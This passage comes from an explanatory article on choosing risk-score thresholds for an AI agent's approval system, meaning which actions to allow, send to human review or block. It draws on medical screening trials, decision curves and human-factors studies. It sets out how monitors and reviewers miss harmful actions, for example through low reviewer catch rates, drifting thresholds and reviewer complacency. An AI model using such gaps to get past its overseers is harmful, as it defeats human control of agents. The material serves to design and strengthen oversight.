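If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, this gives a threshold of 2%, almost the same as before. The difference matters when misses are less serious. If a miss is as bad as four reviews, the threshold is 25%, but if it is as bad as four false alarms, the threshold is 20%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because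 one of the 10 biopsies finds the cancer. A designer who asks an overseer for a ratio should therefore say whether it counts all reviews or only false alarms.

In the running example, if a miss costs 50 reviews, the daily costs are:

| | Reviews | Misses | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 585 | 10 | 500 | 1,085 |
| Threshold B | about 110 | 40 | 2,000 | about 2,110 |

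Threshold A takes about 475 more reviews than B and prevents 30 more misses, so B is better only if preventing a miss is worth fewer than about 16 reviews. The overseer doesn't have to decide whether it is worth 40 reviews or 60, because A is better at both values.

A may still not be the best threshold available. Suppose again that 8 of its 10 daily misses are among the 1,000 allowed actions with the highest scores. Reviewing all 1,000 isn't worthwhile, because preventing those 8 misses is worth only 400 reviews. Reviewing the few actions whose individual risk is above 2% could still be worthwhile.

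These totals assume that reviewers stop every harmful action they see. If they stop only a share s of them, the break-even probability is the cost of a review divided by s times the cost of a miss. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, paid testers blocked 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold rises from 2% to about 15%, because a review that prevents harm less often is worthwhile only when harm is more likely. Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to treatments. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, it is worth taking when a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth of them, the threshold falls to 5%.

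### The signal-detection form

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s from work on radar, gives the same rule for evidence that doesn't yet take the base rate into account. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. With π for the base rate, the overseer should flag a case if its likelihood ratio is at least:

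((1 − π) / π) × (extra cost of flagging a harmless case / extra cost of allowing a harmful one)

Each extra cost is the cost of an error minus the cost of the correct decision. If every flag costs one review and a miss costs as much as 50 reviews, flagging a harmless action costs 1 more than allowing it, and allowing a harmful one costs 49 more than flagging it. At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio required to flag an action is 99 × 1/49, or about 2. If harmful actions become ten times rarer, it rises to about 20.

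The actions between thresholds A and B include 30% of the harmful actions and 4.5% of the harmless ones, so their average likelihood ratio is 6.7. That is enough to justify flagging them at the first base rate but not at the second, as the daily costs confirm:

| | 100 harmful actions a day | 10 harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 1,085 | 559 |
| Threshold B | about 2,110 | 256 |
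| Flag nothing | 5,000 | 500 |

With 10 harmful actions a day, even flagging nothing costs less than using threshold A. The break-even probability is 2% in both columns, but when harm becomes rarer, the same evidence implies a lower probability of harm, so fewer actions reach 2%. The designer therefore has to either keep the score calibrated or raise the threshold as harm becomes rarer.

### Why the data alone can't supply the threshold

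Wynants and colleagues give a version of the formula in which all four outcomes have a cost:

threshold = (false alarm − true negative) / (false alarm + miss − true positive − true negative)

For their ovarian cancer model, they measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They estimate 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0% for a patient correctly left alone. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%.

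Wynants and colleagues use this calculation to answer the second of their three myths, that a statistician can work out the best threshold from the data. One common data-driven rule picks the threshold with the fewest wrong classifications, which is 31% for this model. That rule treats an undetected cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. With the costs above and the error rates they report, about 105 of every 1,000 patients would die or become severely ill at a threshold of 31%, compared with about 80 at 6%. The 31% figure is also partly due to chance in the sample. A perfectly calibrated model would make the fewest errors at 50%, and another group of patients could easily give a different figure.

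Wynants and colleagues also call it a myth that risk groups are more useful than the risks themselves. With a threshold of 31%, patients with risks of 1% and 30% are both "low risk", though a doctor might well want to follow them up differently. They accept that groups help in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. An agent's approval system has to decide that quickly thousands of times a day, but the designer can still keep the exact score for cases that reach a person.

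The threshold is separate from the model, as American guidelines on preventing heart disease show. In 2013, two heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment, and a government task force later raised it.

Costs are often uncertain, so Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest and largest number of false alarms that would be reasonable for one detected case, then checking the model across the range of thresholds these imply. Small errors in the threshold do little harm, because they only affect cases where reviewing the action is about as good as allowing it. If the right threshold for the agent is 2% and the overseer rounds it to 2.5%, the expected loss from each action wrongly allowed is at most a quarter of a review. If they round it to 10%, the loss can be as high as four reviews per action. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in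 clinical practice* warns that memorable cut-offs in medicine add risk in this way when they are far from the best value.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Once an overseer has a range of reasonable thresholds, they can compare scorers across it. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed doing this with net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from correct flags after converting them to the same unit:

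net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × (t / (1 − t))

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. The last factor is the weight of a false alarm relative to a correct flag. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

In Vickers and colleagues' main example, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test have a dangerous prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, so of every 100 men it correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags 9. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100 men, equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would find all 10 cancers but lead to 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0.

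A decision curve plots this calculation over a range of thresholds. Three points on the curves, per 100 men, are:

| Threshold | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 | 0 |

The test is the best of the three options for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A man worried enough about cancer to have a threshold of 5% should skip the test and have the biopsy. Vickers and colleagues stop their curves at a threshold of 20%, because they think nobody should require a higher risk before agreeing to a prostate biopsy.

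Net benefit depends on calibration as well as discrimination, so it can reveal problems that the AUROC misses. If a developer divided every predicted risk by ten, a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and would probably decline the biopsy, so the net benefit would fall. It is also worth comparing AI scorers with flagging everything and flagging nothing, because developers often compare them only with each other. For the agent, if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, threshold A has a net benefit of 80 harmful actions a day and B has 59. Flagging everything has a net benefit of −98, which is worse than flagging nothing, which has a net benefit of zero.

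Net benefit leaves out the burden of producing the score. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting it as a "test harm". To estimate it, they ask how many cases the user would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the answer is 1,000, the harm is 0.1 per 100 cases. If a scorer delays each action by a second, that delay could be subtracted in the same way.

### Thresholds set by capacity

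Many organisations start from the number of cases their staff can handle. If the agent's reviewers can check 300 actions a day, the overseer can send them the 300 with the highest scores, which puts the threshold somewhere between A and B. This choice implies a ratio between the cost of missing a harmful action and the cost of a review, even if no one has discussed either. If the lowest-scoring of the 300 actions has a 5% chance of being harmful, and nothing less risky is reviewed, the organisation is acting as if a miss cost 20 times as much as a review.

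The overseer can compare this with how bad they believe a miss is. If they believe it is as bad as losing the time for 50 reviews, the team is too small. Checking one more action with a risk just under 5% would prevent harm equivalent to nearly two and a half reviews, and hiring would be worthwhile until the lowest risk under review fell to 2%. If the lowest risk under review were instead 0.5%, some of the reviewers' time would be better spent elsewhere.

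Setting the threshold by a fixed review capacity also lets the implied ratio of miss cost to review cost change without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the agent's workload doubles and the 300 riskiest actions now all have risks above 12%. The organisation is then acting as if a miss were about eight times as costly as a review, though misses are as harmful as before. During an attack, when many more actions are harmful, the rule still selects 300. A safer design keeps the threshold derived from costs, counts the actions that exceed it but can't be reviewed in time, and has a rule for them, such as holding them until the next day.

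In some settings, the cost assigned to a false alarm should reflect the shortage of capacity. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm delays treatment for patients who need it, so it should count for more.

#### A fixed share of women for MRI

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI shows how to estimate the ratio behind such a cut-off. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial used an AI score to choose women for an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. MRI finds more cancers than mammography, but hospitals lack trained staff. The researchers also assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. They set the cut-off at 1.97, which selected the top 8% of women in the development data. In the trial, it selected 6.9% of 59,354 women,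 so the fixed cut-off didn't produce exactly the planned number of scans. That difference would matter to a hospital with no spare appointments.

The MRI scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in an earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results, published on 30 November. Over 27 months, cancers that screening had failed to catch early occurred in 4.8 of every 1,000 women assigned to MRI and 26.1 of every 1,000 women not assigned to it. That is about one fewer such cancer for every 47 women assigned to a scan. But the groups were small, so these rates represent only about 3 and 17 women.

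The figure of 47 scans is an average over all the women selected. Women just above the cut-off presumably benefit less, so a health service that adopts this cut-off is implicitly judging that preventing one late detection is worth more than 47 scans. It could use figures from women near the cut-off to decide whether selecting 5% or 10% of women would be better.

### Assigning radiologists by score: the MASAI trial

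In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for scores of 8 or above, marks on suspicious areas. A further cut-off at 9.8 picked out roughly the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

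Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Per 1,000 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72 | 2 |
| Highest-risk part of 10 | 490 | 136 | 278 | 2 |

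The developer designed each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% received a score of 10. As with the MRI cut-off, the local population differed from the one used to set the scale.

In the full trial of about 106,000 participants, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group with standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the false-alarm rate was practically the same.

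Detecting more cancers could simply mean detecting more harmless ones, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group narrowly met this condition. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

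This is strong evidence that a score can direct scarce attention without missing more cancers. It doesn't show that 10 is the best cut-off, because every woman in the AI group had the same cut-off and the gain in sensitivity may be largely due to the scores and marks that radiologists saw. The results also come from only one version of the software. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 87.1% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10 with an older version and 93.5% with a newer one.

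The cut-off does imply a rough cost ratio. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly a tenth more than one reader alone. If that proportion were the same at every score, which nobody has shown, second readings at scores of 8 and 9 would find about 3 more cancers, or one for every 2,100 readings. Second readings at a score of 10 would find about 19 more, or one for every 150. A cut-off of 10 would then suit a screening service that considers one more detected cancer worth over 150 readings but under 2,100. This range is so wide that many services could agree on the cut-off without agreeing on how many readings a detected cancer is worth.

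### Allow, ask or block

An agent's approval system can often allow an action, ask a person, or block it, so it needs two thresholds. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper also uses two thresholds, for medical decisions. The doctor should neither test nor treat below one probability of disease, and should treat without testing above a higher one. Between the two, the test is worthwhile because the result could change the decision.

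Suppose a review costs 1, allowing a harmful action costs 50, and blocking a harmless one costs 5, because the user has to find another way to finish the job. If an action has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs 50p on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − p). If reviewers always decide correctly, reviewing it costs 1. The policy with the lowest average cost is then to allow actions with a risk below 2%, review those between 2% and 80%, and block the rest.

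If reviewers let through some of the harmful actions they see, asking costs 1 plus 50p times the share they let through. The thresholds change a great deal:

| Harmful actions that reviewers stop | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 2% | 2% to 80% | above 80% |
| 80% | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 27% | above 27% |
| 13.6% | below 9% | never | above 9% |

In the last row, a review prevents so little harm that asking is never the best option, and the system needs only one threshold. An overseer who wants a wide "ask" band should therefore first measure how many planted harmful actions the reviewers stop. The width of the band can also affect how many they stop. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a system that asks for confirmation too often trains its users to approve everything, so a threshold chosen only to prevent machine errors can cause human errors.

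Blocking an action can harm the user even when the block is correct, and this usually gets too little attention. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a flat and then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's entire bank history. A security monitor correctly blocks the transaction, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. When even a correct block does serious harm, the upper threshold should be higher, so that more cases go to the user.

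#### Actions that nobody can undo

Bhatia and Neuman argue that the required confidence should depend mainly on whether the action is reversible. The break-even formula already tends to set lower thresholds for irreversible actions. If restoring a deleted table from a backup takes staff as long as 20 reviews, the threshold for asking is 5%. If there is no backup and the loss is equivalent to 5,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.02%.

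Reversibility is a good guide when nobody can estimate the loss from an action, because a designer can often tell from the type of command whether it can be undone. It is a poor substitute for an available estimate, because some irreversible actions are trivial, such as deleting a temporary file, and some reversible ones are expensive, such as taking a payment system offline for an hour. Reversibility is probably most useful for sorting actions into a few classes, each with its own threshold.

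For the most serious class, a threshold may not be practical. To show that actions scored just below 0.02% are that safe, people would have to label about 15,000 of them and find no harm. An overseer without that evidence can require approval for every action in that class, whatever its score.

The threshold should be much higher when the response to a flag can't be undone. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a score that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. Nearly 70% of the patients above its cut-off survived. A flag that is right about 30% of the time could be very useful for deciding whom to monitor more closely, but it would be disastrous as a reason to withdraw life support. The researchers say that nobody should use the cut-off that way.

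### Stating a tolerated error rate

Some overseers can't put a ratio on costs but can say which error rate they would accept. Conformal risk control, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds a threshold to match. The overseer chooses a loss that can only stay the same or fall as the system becomes more cautious, such as missing a harmful action, and a tolerated average, α. The designer then takes n labelled cases and picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

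(total loss on the n cases + largest possible loss on one case) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added term counts the next case as having the worst possible loss, so the expected loss on that case is at most α.

Suppose the overseer will accept missing 10% of harmful actions, and the designer has the 200 harmful actions from the labelled sample of 20,000. A miss has a loss of 1 and a catch has a loss of 0. The designer can allow up to 19 misses, because (19 + 1) / 201 is just under 10%. The threshold is the highest score at which the system would have missed no more than 19 of the 200. To guarantee a miss rate of 1%, the designer would need at least 99 harmful actions, and with exactly 99 could allow no misses.

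The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same source. An attacker who tries a new trick breaks this assumption, and so does a designer who takes the labelled cases only from earlier flags or also uses them to train the scorer. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good. If the scores were random, the method would still keep misses to 10% by flagging about 90% of all actions.

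The 10% is also an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. With this sample, the true miss rate could easily be between 6% and 14%. Related methods limit the rate with a stated confidence, but they produce more flags. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 10%, the designer could allow only 12 misses among the 200. Neither approach limits the miss rate for each kind of action separately, so an overall rate of 10% could include 2% for deleted files and 60% for leaked passwords. To prevent this, the designer needs enough cases of each kind to set a separate threshold for it.

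The wording of the tolerated rate also matters. In this sample, "miss at most 10% of harmful actions" and "miss at most one harmful action per 1,000 actions" give the same threshold. If harm later becomes twice as common but otherwise looks the same, the threshold will still meet the first target but fail the second.

Finally, the method ignores the work of reviewing flags. Threshold A misses 10% of harmful actions whether there are 100 a day or 10, so an overseer with that target would keep it in both cases. With 10 a day, the overseer does about 56 reviews for each harmful action caught, which is more than the catch is worth if a miss is as bad as 50 reviews. Conformal risk control is therefore most useful when a law or contract fixes the error rate, or when an overseer can check the resulting number of flags and revise the target.

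### Grading a calculus exam

In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) looked for a threshold by comparing accuracy and workload at several settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded handwritten answers from 342 first-year students at ETH Zurich, using the same rubric as the teaching assistants. Without any filter, the AI's total scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' totals. The researchers considered this good enough for practice exercises but not for an exam that counts.

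They then gave each grading decision a risk score. A statistical model estimated each student's ability and each criterion's difficulty, and used these to calculate an expected mark between 0 and 1. The risk was the distance between the expected mark and the AI's mark. If a strong student with an expected mark of 0.9 got 0, the risk was 0.9, and the decision went to a person.

| Rule for accepting the AI's mark | Fit with the assistants (R²) | Left to people |
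|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.85 | 0% |
| Risk up to 0.3 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Risk up to 0.2, and a mark of at least 0.1 | 0.95 | about 70% |

The last row has both a stricter risk limit and a minimum mark. The AI gave partial marks in only 8% of cases, so with the minimum mark, a person reviews nearly every answer that the AI marked wrong. The figures don't show how much each change contributed to the better fit or the extra work.

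The minimum is useful because the risk score measures how surprising a mark is, not how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a weak student with an expected mark of 0.2 gives a correct answer and the AI wrongly gives it 0. The risk is only 0.2, so the wrong mark would pass under either risk limit. Kortemeyer and colleagues note that AI graders tend to reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. In one case, the AI gave no credit for later steps that were correct but built on an early slip. The expected marks also came from the AI's own grading, so an error it made for nearly every student would not look surprising.

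A university can't derive a break-even threshold from these results, because an R² of 0.95 doesn't measure how many marks are wrong. Moving from the looser rule to the stricter one adds about 510 human decisions per 1,000. Each correction would take about 10 of those extra decisions if the stricter rule corrected 50 wrong marks, or about 100 if it corrected 5. If the university knew how many marks the stricter rule would correct, it could decide whether fairness to the affected students was worth the assistants' time.

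## How people set thresholds and what to show them

The university could also skip the arithmetic, pick a threshold that feels right and adjust it after seeing the results. Since the 1990s, human-factors researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly with students and simulated alarms. People usually move a threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and they adjust it especially little when the consequences of errors change.

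### Two experiments with an adjustable alarm

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010), 72 engineering students ran a simulated factory inspection. For each product, a system showed red for "probably faulty" or green for "probably intact", and the student decided whether to make the product or reject it. The students had no other evidence, so their results depended mainly on where they set the system's threshold. They set it by clicking on a bar and could move it after every 10 products.

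Each student worked through four batches of 40 products. Either 15% or 85% of the products in a batch were faulty. In two of the batches, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in the other two the penalties were reversed. The screen always showed the fault rate and the penalties. A third of the students saw nothing else. Another third also saw the predictive values of any setting they tried, meaning the share of red signals and the share of green signals that would be right. The rest also saw the setting's hit rate and false-alarm rate instead of predictive values.

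The bar ran from −4 to 4, in units of the logarithm of β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold. At 0, the system gave a red signal whenever the evidence favoured a fault, and higher settings required stronger evidence. The table compares the best change in the setting with the average change students made.

| What changed | Best change | With predictive values | With hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
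| Faults became rarer (85% to 15%) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| False alarms became the costlier error | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Students who saw predictive values responded almost perfectly to the fault rate but hardly at all to the costs. When false alarms became nearly six times as costly relative to misses, settings in all three groups moved by less than 0.5 instead of the correct 1.7. The students acted as if false alarms had become only about 1.6 times as costly.

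Psychologists call this under-adjustment "sluggish beta". When the best threshold is very high or very low, people choose one that is less extreme. Researchers had often seen this in experiments where people judged each case themselves, using an unstated threshold. Botzer and colleagues showed that it also happens when people set the threshold directly and can look up the consequences.

Students who saw predictive values lost 8.7 points per product on average. Those who saw hit and false-alarm rates lost 9.9, and those who saw neither lost 11.8. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. Based on the paper's error rates, a student who chose the best setting for each batch would have lost about 5 points per product, and one who left the marker in the middle throughout and obeyed every signal would have lost about 9. Being able to adjust the threshold therefore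 barely reduced losses in this task, even with the best display. Part of the loss came from overruling the signal, which students did 5% to 10% of the time although they knew nothing else about the product.

The second experiment, with 57 students, compared the two kinds of change more directly. In the starting batch, 30% of the products were faulty and a false alarm cost 2.4 times as much as a miss. Botzer and colleagues then either raised the fault rate to 85% or made a miss 5.6 times as costly as a false alarm. They chose these figures so that both changes required the same new setting.

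| Batch | Best setting | With predictive values | With hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting batch | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Faults more common | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Misses costlier | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

With predictive values, students moved their thresholds slightly too far when the fault rate changed, but only about a third as far as needed when the costs changed. With hit and false-alarm rates, they moved them about a third as far as needed in both cases. Students scored better with either display than with no display.

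#### A rule of thumb that leaves out costs

After the second experiment, many students said they had looked for a setting where one displayed figure was about 95% and the other about 85%. For students who saw predictive values, this rule worked well when the fault rate changed, because predictive values depend on the fault rate. But the rule leaves out costs. In the batch with costlier misses, 69% of red signals are right at the best setting. Students who saw predictive values chose settings at which 82% were right, so they missed more faults than they should have. When costs mattered most, the predictive-value display led to worse settings than the other displays. Botzer and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to accept that a good threshold can have a mediocre predictive value.

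This matters a great deal for AI risk scores because harm is usually rare. If a miss is as bad as 50 reviews, threshold A is a good choice for the agent in the running example, even though only 15% of the flags at A are correct. If the overseer wanted 80% of flags to be correct, the system would catch only about 37 of the 100 harmful actions each day, assuming the scorer's error rates continue along the same curve beyond threshold B. Each day's misses and reviews together would be as bad as about 3,200 reviews, compared with 1,085 at A.

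Botzer and colleagues predict this kind of mistake for faults rarer than one in 1,000, but they didn't test that prediction. They recommend predictive values only where faults are not very rare. The students in their study had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a familiar standard. Overseers with other training may aim for a different number, though probably still a high one.

### Why experience doesn't correct the setting

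In an experiment that Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen published in 1998, people moved an adjustable warning threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. According to Botzer and colleagues, they still did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. Both findings can be true because a small move away from the best threshold does little harm, but this doesn't protect an overseer who starts far from it.

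*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) identifies two difficulties people have in choosing a threshold well. They struggle to work out the right one, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the information they need. The agent's overseer has both problems. At threshold A, 495 false alarms reach the review queue every day, while the 10 daily misses go unnoticed until something breaks. An overseer who learns only from what they see will tend to move towards B. The queue will then shrink and the reviewers will stop complaining, so the move will seem to have worked, although misses will have risen from 10 a day to 40.

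People may not notice which setting helps them more. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct passages of text with a simulated spell-checker at two settings. The sensitive setting marked every misspelling but also many correct words, while the stricter one raised fewer false alarms but missed some errors. On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made almost no difference to the better editors. Thirty-five people preferred one setting, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one with which they had made fewer errors. Neither better spellers nor people for whom the choice made a bigger difference chose better. With only 35 people, a weak tendency to choose well could have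 gone undetected, but it would be too weak for an organisation to rely on.

The spell-checker results also show why a threshold that is right for the scorer alone may be wrong for the scorer and a person together. *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) models a driver and a warning device as a team of two decision-makers. In this model, the device's best threshold generally differs from the one that would be best if it worked alone. When reviewers have evidence that the scorer lacks, the designer should therefore compare thresholds by the decisions people reach with the flags, not only by the flags themselves.

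#### Evidence in favour of letting people choose

*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) reports a more encouraging result. In a simulated computer security task, participants who could choose their warning system's threshold trusted the system more, found the work less demanding, followed more of the alarms and performed better than those given a fixed, low threshold.

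However, most people who could choose picked a higher threshold than the fixed one, so they also had fewer false alarms. Without a third group given a fixed, higher threshold, we can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of a better threshold. Choices also depended on personality, since people who took more financial risks set higher thresholds. That is acceptable when someone protects only their own computer, but an organisation wouldn't want its level of protection to depend on who is on duty.

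Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they have chosen well. Botzer and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which users of forecasting software were happier when they could change the forecasting model. The users' forecasts didn't improve overall, because some of them chose worse models.

### Sliders and presets

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked specialists directly about an AI system's threshold. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in patients' overnight recordings. An AI system suggested where arousals began. Its developers had set a low threshold because they considered a missed arousal worse than a false suggestion.

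Three of the eight thought the threshold was right, four wanted it higher and one wanted it lower. Those who wanted it higher mostly wanted to save time. One explained that they would rather mark a few missed arousals themselves than delete many false ones. Yet six of the eight opposed a slider that would have let them change the threshold.

The scorers' results are a reason to be cautious about that wish. By the standard used to train the AI, scorers working with it found 55% of the arousals on average, while the AI alone found 81%. A higher threshold would have removed some suggestions they needed. But that standard reflects the individual styles of the scorers who contributed to it, and professionals often disagree about arousals, so the scorers working with the AI may have been right to reject some of its suggestions.

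Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead of a slider. They didn't test this, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose the agent's overseer can choose threshold A, threshold B or a setting in between that flags 300 actions a day. If the error rates change smoothly from A to B, the middle setting catches about 81 harmful actions. For any overseer who considers a miss as bad as 5 to 50 reviews, the best of these three presets produces a combined loss from misses and reviews at most about 8% higher than the ideal threshold. Choosing the wrong preset can add much more, since B's loss is nearly twice A's if a miss is as bad as 50 reviews. An overseer therefore loses little from having only three choices, and the designer can focus on helping them pick the right one.

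A slider still makes sense for someone who can test settings on logged cases, such as the engineer who prepares the presets. Presets need regular replacement, because one that flags 300 actions a day this month may flag 500 after the agent gets new tasks.

### How rare cases and false alarms change people's judgement

Moving a threshold also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. At B, 55% of the actions in the agent's review queue are harmful, compared with 15% at A. Psychologists have found that such a change can alter people's own standards, in either direction.

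In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When the researchers made unethical proposals rarer, people began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier. The same effect made harmless faces look threatening once threatening ones were rare. In a version with coloured dots, making the target colour more common had the opposite effect. A later experiment, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found the same pattern in judgements about psychiatric symptoms, but the effects were small.

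People who search images for rare targets usually change in the other direction and become more reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, including studies of luggage scans and medical images. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, although they could still tell targets from other objects equally well. In some studies, the share of targets that people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% only because targets had become rarer. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

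Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that people became stricter about calling something a target when they learned after each case whether they had been right, and looser when they didn't. If targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested this with images of cancerous and normal blood cells. Both experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare cancer cells when they got feedback, but neither group's standard changed significantly without it. Expertise can matter too, as in *Hip fracture or not?*, where experts reported fractures less readily when they were rare, while novices reported them more readily.

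This could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of the 60 harmful actions flagged each day at B, or 54. At A the system flags 90 harmful actions a day, but if reviewers miss 40% of them because they are rarer in the queue, they again stop only 54, after more than five times as many reviews. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, since targets in most of these studies were much rarer than 15%. Planted test cases mixed into the queue at each preset would measure this loss.

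A possible remedy comes from luggage screening. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a short burst of cases with many targets and immediate feedback, then a long series with few targets and no feedback. The burst made people more willing to report targets, and the effect lasted into the long series. Reviewers of an agent's actions could similarly start each shift with a practice set in which half the actions are harmful.

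#### What people do after many false alarms

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that operators often respond slowly or not at all to warnings when few of them are true. But people can also check for themselves before deciding. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) had 72 students look for the digit 3 in a blurry picture shown for one second. An alarm system indicated whether the digit was there, and the students could give up 2 points for another look before giving an answer worth 10.

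When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, students whose system was prone to false alarms often looked again after both alarms and all-clear signals. Those whose system was prone to misses looked again mainly after all-clear signals. The extra false alarms had therefore made students trust even the all-clear signals less, although these were right as often as a balanced system's. When the researchers described the same task as sorting tissue, students with the false-alarm-prone system looked again less often than anyone else. How reviewers respond to false alarms thus depends on how much seems to be at stake and how easily they can check.

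Research on weather warnings also casts some doubt on the "cry wolf" idea that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* (2017) found that people strongly wanted warnings, and that those who had experienced false alarms tended to have a heightened sense of danger. But these were self-reported beliefs, and someone who wants tornado warnings may still not take shelter when one is issued.

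People are also influenced when an AI system shows them nothing. One of the sleep scorers came to trust the AI so much that they looked only at its suggestions, and finished a recording in 5 minutes instead of the typical 18. Someone who works this way misses every arousal below the threshold. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested how hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' illness with a system that withholds its advice when it is unsure. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm from following bad advice, but made clinicians miss more of the causes. An overseer who raises a threshold to spare people poor suggestions should therefore check what people do when they see no suggestion.

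### A display for the agent's overseer

When a threshold can be worked out from costs, Botzer and colleagues recommend setting it automatically. A good display can combine this with human judgement. It first asks the overseer how many reviews they would do to prevent one miss, then suggests a preset and shows the expected results of all three. For the agent, the main part could look like this:

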